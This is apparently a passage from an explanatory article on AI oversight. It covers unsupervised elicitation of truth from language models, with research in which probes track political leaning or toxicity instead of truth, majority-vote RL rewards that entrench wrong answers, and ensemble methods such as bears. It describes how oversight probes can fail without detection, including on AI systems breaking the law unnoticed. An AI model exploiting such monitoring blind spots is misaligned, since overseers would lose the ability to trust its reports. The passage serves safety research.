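1 − √[ (−4χ* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ]

Suppose χ* is −100, meaning the true labels take 100 bits to describe given what the model has already learned. With δ = 0.05, 10,000 correct labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, but 400 guarantee nothing. The researchers offer only a conjecture for training without any correct labels.

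### Political leaning in place of truth

Most benchmarks are unusually easy for unsupervised methods because truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Callum Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these advantages. They tested several kinds of probe, along with bootstrapping, which they used in place of ICM because it needs less compute. They trained one probe on labels from an easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 that answered without written reasoning.

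The researchers began by adding distractions to pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. In one version, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given the answer in one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. It fell by less than 5 points when the researchers added extra punctuation to a random solution, and by less than 2 when they changed the tense. They suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it was more salient.

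Another test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and most methods' answers still did when the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the model's activations.

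The same thing happened with comments from news sites. The task was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

This may be because the small model hadn't learned the facts. A statement's political leaning is usually clear from its wording, but checking whether the statement is true may require knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks. A stronger model might do better, but an overseer would have the same problem with any question where the model has learned less about the truth than about something else in the text.

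The datasets with unequal numbers of true and false examples included records of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe record above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training records were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

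Imbalance did not always hurt. On GSM8K, two kinds of unsupervised probe did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but much worse when all were right.

The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions. The researchers measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores)

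Suppose a method gives right solutions a score of +1 and wrong ones −1. Its relative confidence is 1 if it gives every opinion 0, but only 0.5 if it gives half the opinions +1 and half −1. All the unsupervised methods, and the probe trained on comparing numbers, had a relative confidence below 0.6. Summarizing the work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapping classified all politically liberal answers as correct, while some other methods learned to separate math from politics.

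### Salience as a tie-breaker

In the LIAR test, "factually correct" has come to mean something like "politically left" or "politically right". A model that answers this way doesn't contradict itself, and its labels are easy to predict from one another. Logical consistency doesn't rule out this labeling, just as the driving rule doesn't rule out confusing pedestrians with red lights, so which labeling the model produces depends on which concept is more salient to it.

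The driving model acts correctly even though its concepts are wrong. In LIAR, the misgrounded concept is the answer itself, so anyone with a list of the correct answers would see the failure. It resembles a reasoning shortcut only for an overseer who has no such list and relies on consistency.

In the driving model, the intended map ties with its rivals for the best possible score. In ICM, the rival can score higher than the truth, because mutual predictability favors salient concepts. When that happens, a more thorough search would find the wrong labels more reliably. This is worse than an ordinary shortcut and closer to Scallop's faulty programs, which gave the right answer only when the symbols were false.

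Good results on an ordinary benchmark do not rule this out. Suppose a rival concept, such as what experts believe, agrees with the truth on 95% of the questions. A model that has learned only the rival concept will score 95%, and so will a model that has learned the truth but makes random mistakes on 5% of the questions. On the questions where experts are wrong, the first model will always be wrong and the second will still be right 95% of the time, but these questions make up only 5% of the benchmark.

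TruthfulQA contains many common misconceptions, so a high score is evidence that a model hasn't simply learned popular belief. The gender task also separates the truth from people's guesses. Neither contains questions that all experts get wrong, since their creators could not have labeled them correctly. Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure may go undetected in the applications that matter most, such as catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

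### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for matching the majority of its own answers. This kind of training led a small model to answer 0 to science questions it had already solved. Other methods reward responses in which the model was confident.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed what these rewards do. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer, and β the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update would raise p to

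p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model eventually gives only that answer. In this limit, responses that reach the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had before training. The reward therefore doesn't favor a response with true reasoning over one that reaches the same answer through a misgrounded concept.

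The method depends on the model already being right more than half the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with two possible answers, the majority in a large sample is wrong whenever each response has less than a 50% chance of being correct. If that chance is 40%, a vote of three picks the right answer about 35% of the time, and larger votes do worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the training as a race between the leading answers.

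In experiments by He and colleagues, training a small model on the majority vote among its own answers at first improved it as much as training on correct answers, and sometimes more. Then its answers became more and more consistent while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some confidence rewards failed more obviously, producing very short or repetitive answers.

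The researchers also used a confidence reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the other three, its most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training didn't collapse on datasets of 128 problems or fewer. The researchers picked 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, every label the model trained on was incorrect, yet its scores on other math benchmarks improved. They think a small dataset changes the model too little to damage its general abilities. Better benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the training labels were correct.

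Many models benefit from this kind of training. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks in *CoRE* (2026), majority-vote training improved accuracy by an average of 20.4 points. A reward that also used confidence and the similarity between responses improved it by an average of 21.7 points.

Overall reward accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose three of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other five each give a different wrong answer. Five of the eight rewards are accurate, because those five responses correctly get nothing, but the model still learns the shared mistake because the other three are rewarded. In an audit in *TRUER* (2026), rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors late in training, while overall reward accuracy remained high.

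He and colleagues recommend checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. These checks can correct a wrong majority, but checking only the answer doesn't test the concepts behind it.

### Training models to disagree

Several predictors can also be used to find out what training has left undecided. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train an ensemble of concept extractors that all lead to the right labels but disagree about the concepts as much as possible. One extractor might call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another might call both "pedestrian". Each would be confident, but their average would give the two concepts equal probability, so the user would know not to trust either.

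The method, bears, trains the extractors one at a time. For extractor number t, it maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of extractors 1 to t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

The middle term measures how much the new extractor's concepts differ from the average, and the last measures the extractor's uncertainty. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance these against predicting the labels correctly.

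In the simplified driving task, a complete ensemble would contain all 27 maps that preserve the action. They would all agree about an empty road. For each of the three stopping scenes, two-thirds of the maps would label the scene as having a pedestrian and two-thirds as having a red light, whichever was really there. Adding the ambulance rule would leave four maps, which would agree about every pedestrian. They would still be evenly split over the traffic light whenever a pedestrian was present, because that is the only thing the two rules don't determine.

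The researchers measured calibration error, roughly the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They compared bears with a single model and with an ordinary ensemble whose diversity term did not use the rules.

| Concepts tested | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in selected sums | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| BDD-OIA, all concepts | 84% | 79% | 58% |
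| BDD-OIA, concepts for driving on or stopping | 75% | 62% | 14% |

The selected sums determine the meaning of 0 but not of the other digits, and bears was appropriately confident about 0 and uncertain about the rest. The ordinary ensemble remained too confident, so training several models and hoping they differ may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues also warn in their survey that agreement among models doesn't prove the concepts are right, because the models may have learned the same shortcut.

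An ensemble can show which concepts are ambiguous, but not what they should mean. Somebody still has to label them, and bears can help choose the most useful labels. In an experiment with colored shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90%, compared with about 75% for labels chosen at random or by a single model's uncertainty.

### Hoping that one predictor is right

Canavan and colleagues tried ensembles for a different purpose, reasoning that a search that returns many concepts might include the right one even if the most salient one is wrong. They combined up to 256 probes, some random and others based on the main directions of variation in the model's activations.

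One way to combine the probes is by consensus. Each probe labels the training examples, and the method reverses a probe's labels if at least half of them disagree with the existing ensemble's. This reduces disagreement, whereas bears is designed to find it. If most of the probes respond to political leaning, the consensus will too.

The other way is to weight each probe by its performance on the number-comparison task, which has correct labels. A probe that scores 0.9 there gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. This should help against a probe for political leaning, which has nothing to do with which number is larger. But it wouldn't help against a probe for what people believe, because people are right about such simple comparisons.

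The ensembles that avoided labeling by political leaning on LIAR still labeled the news comments by toxicity. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles sometimes help but are not reliable.

To keep its candidates plausible, bears needs correct action labels and a correct rule, and then concept labels to choose among those candidates. Unsupervised elicitation has neither the rule nor the correct answers to narrow down its candidates. Like Jayabahu's probes, it needs at least a few reliable labels on cases where the truth and competing concepts give different answers.

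An overseer could use disagreement between predictors to find those cases, much as bears does. For a political statement, a fact-checker could then supply the answer. In the vault, a probe that tracks the diamond and one that tracks what people believe would disagree about a hidden theft. This would warn the overseer, who would still need another way to find out whether the diamond was there.
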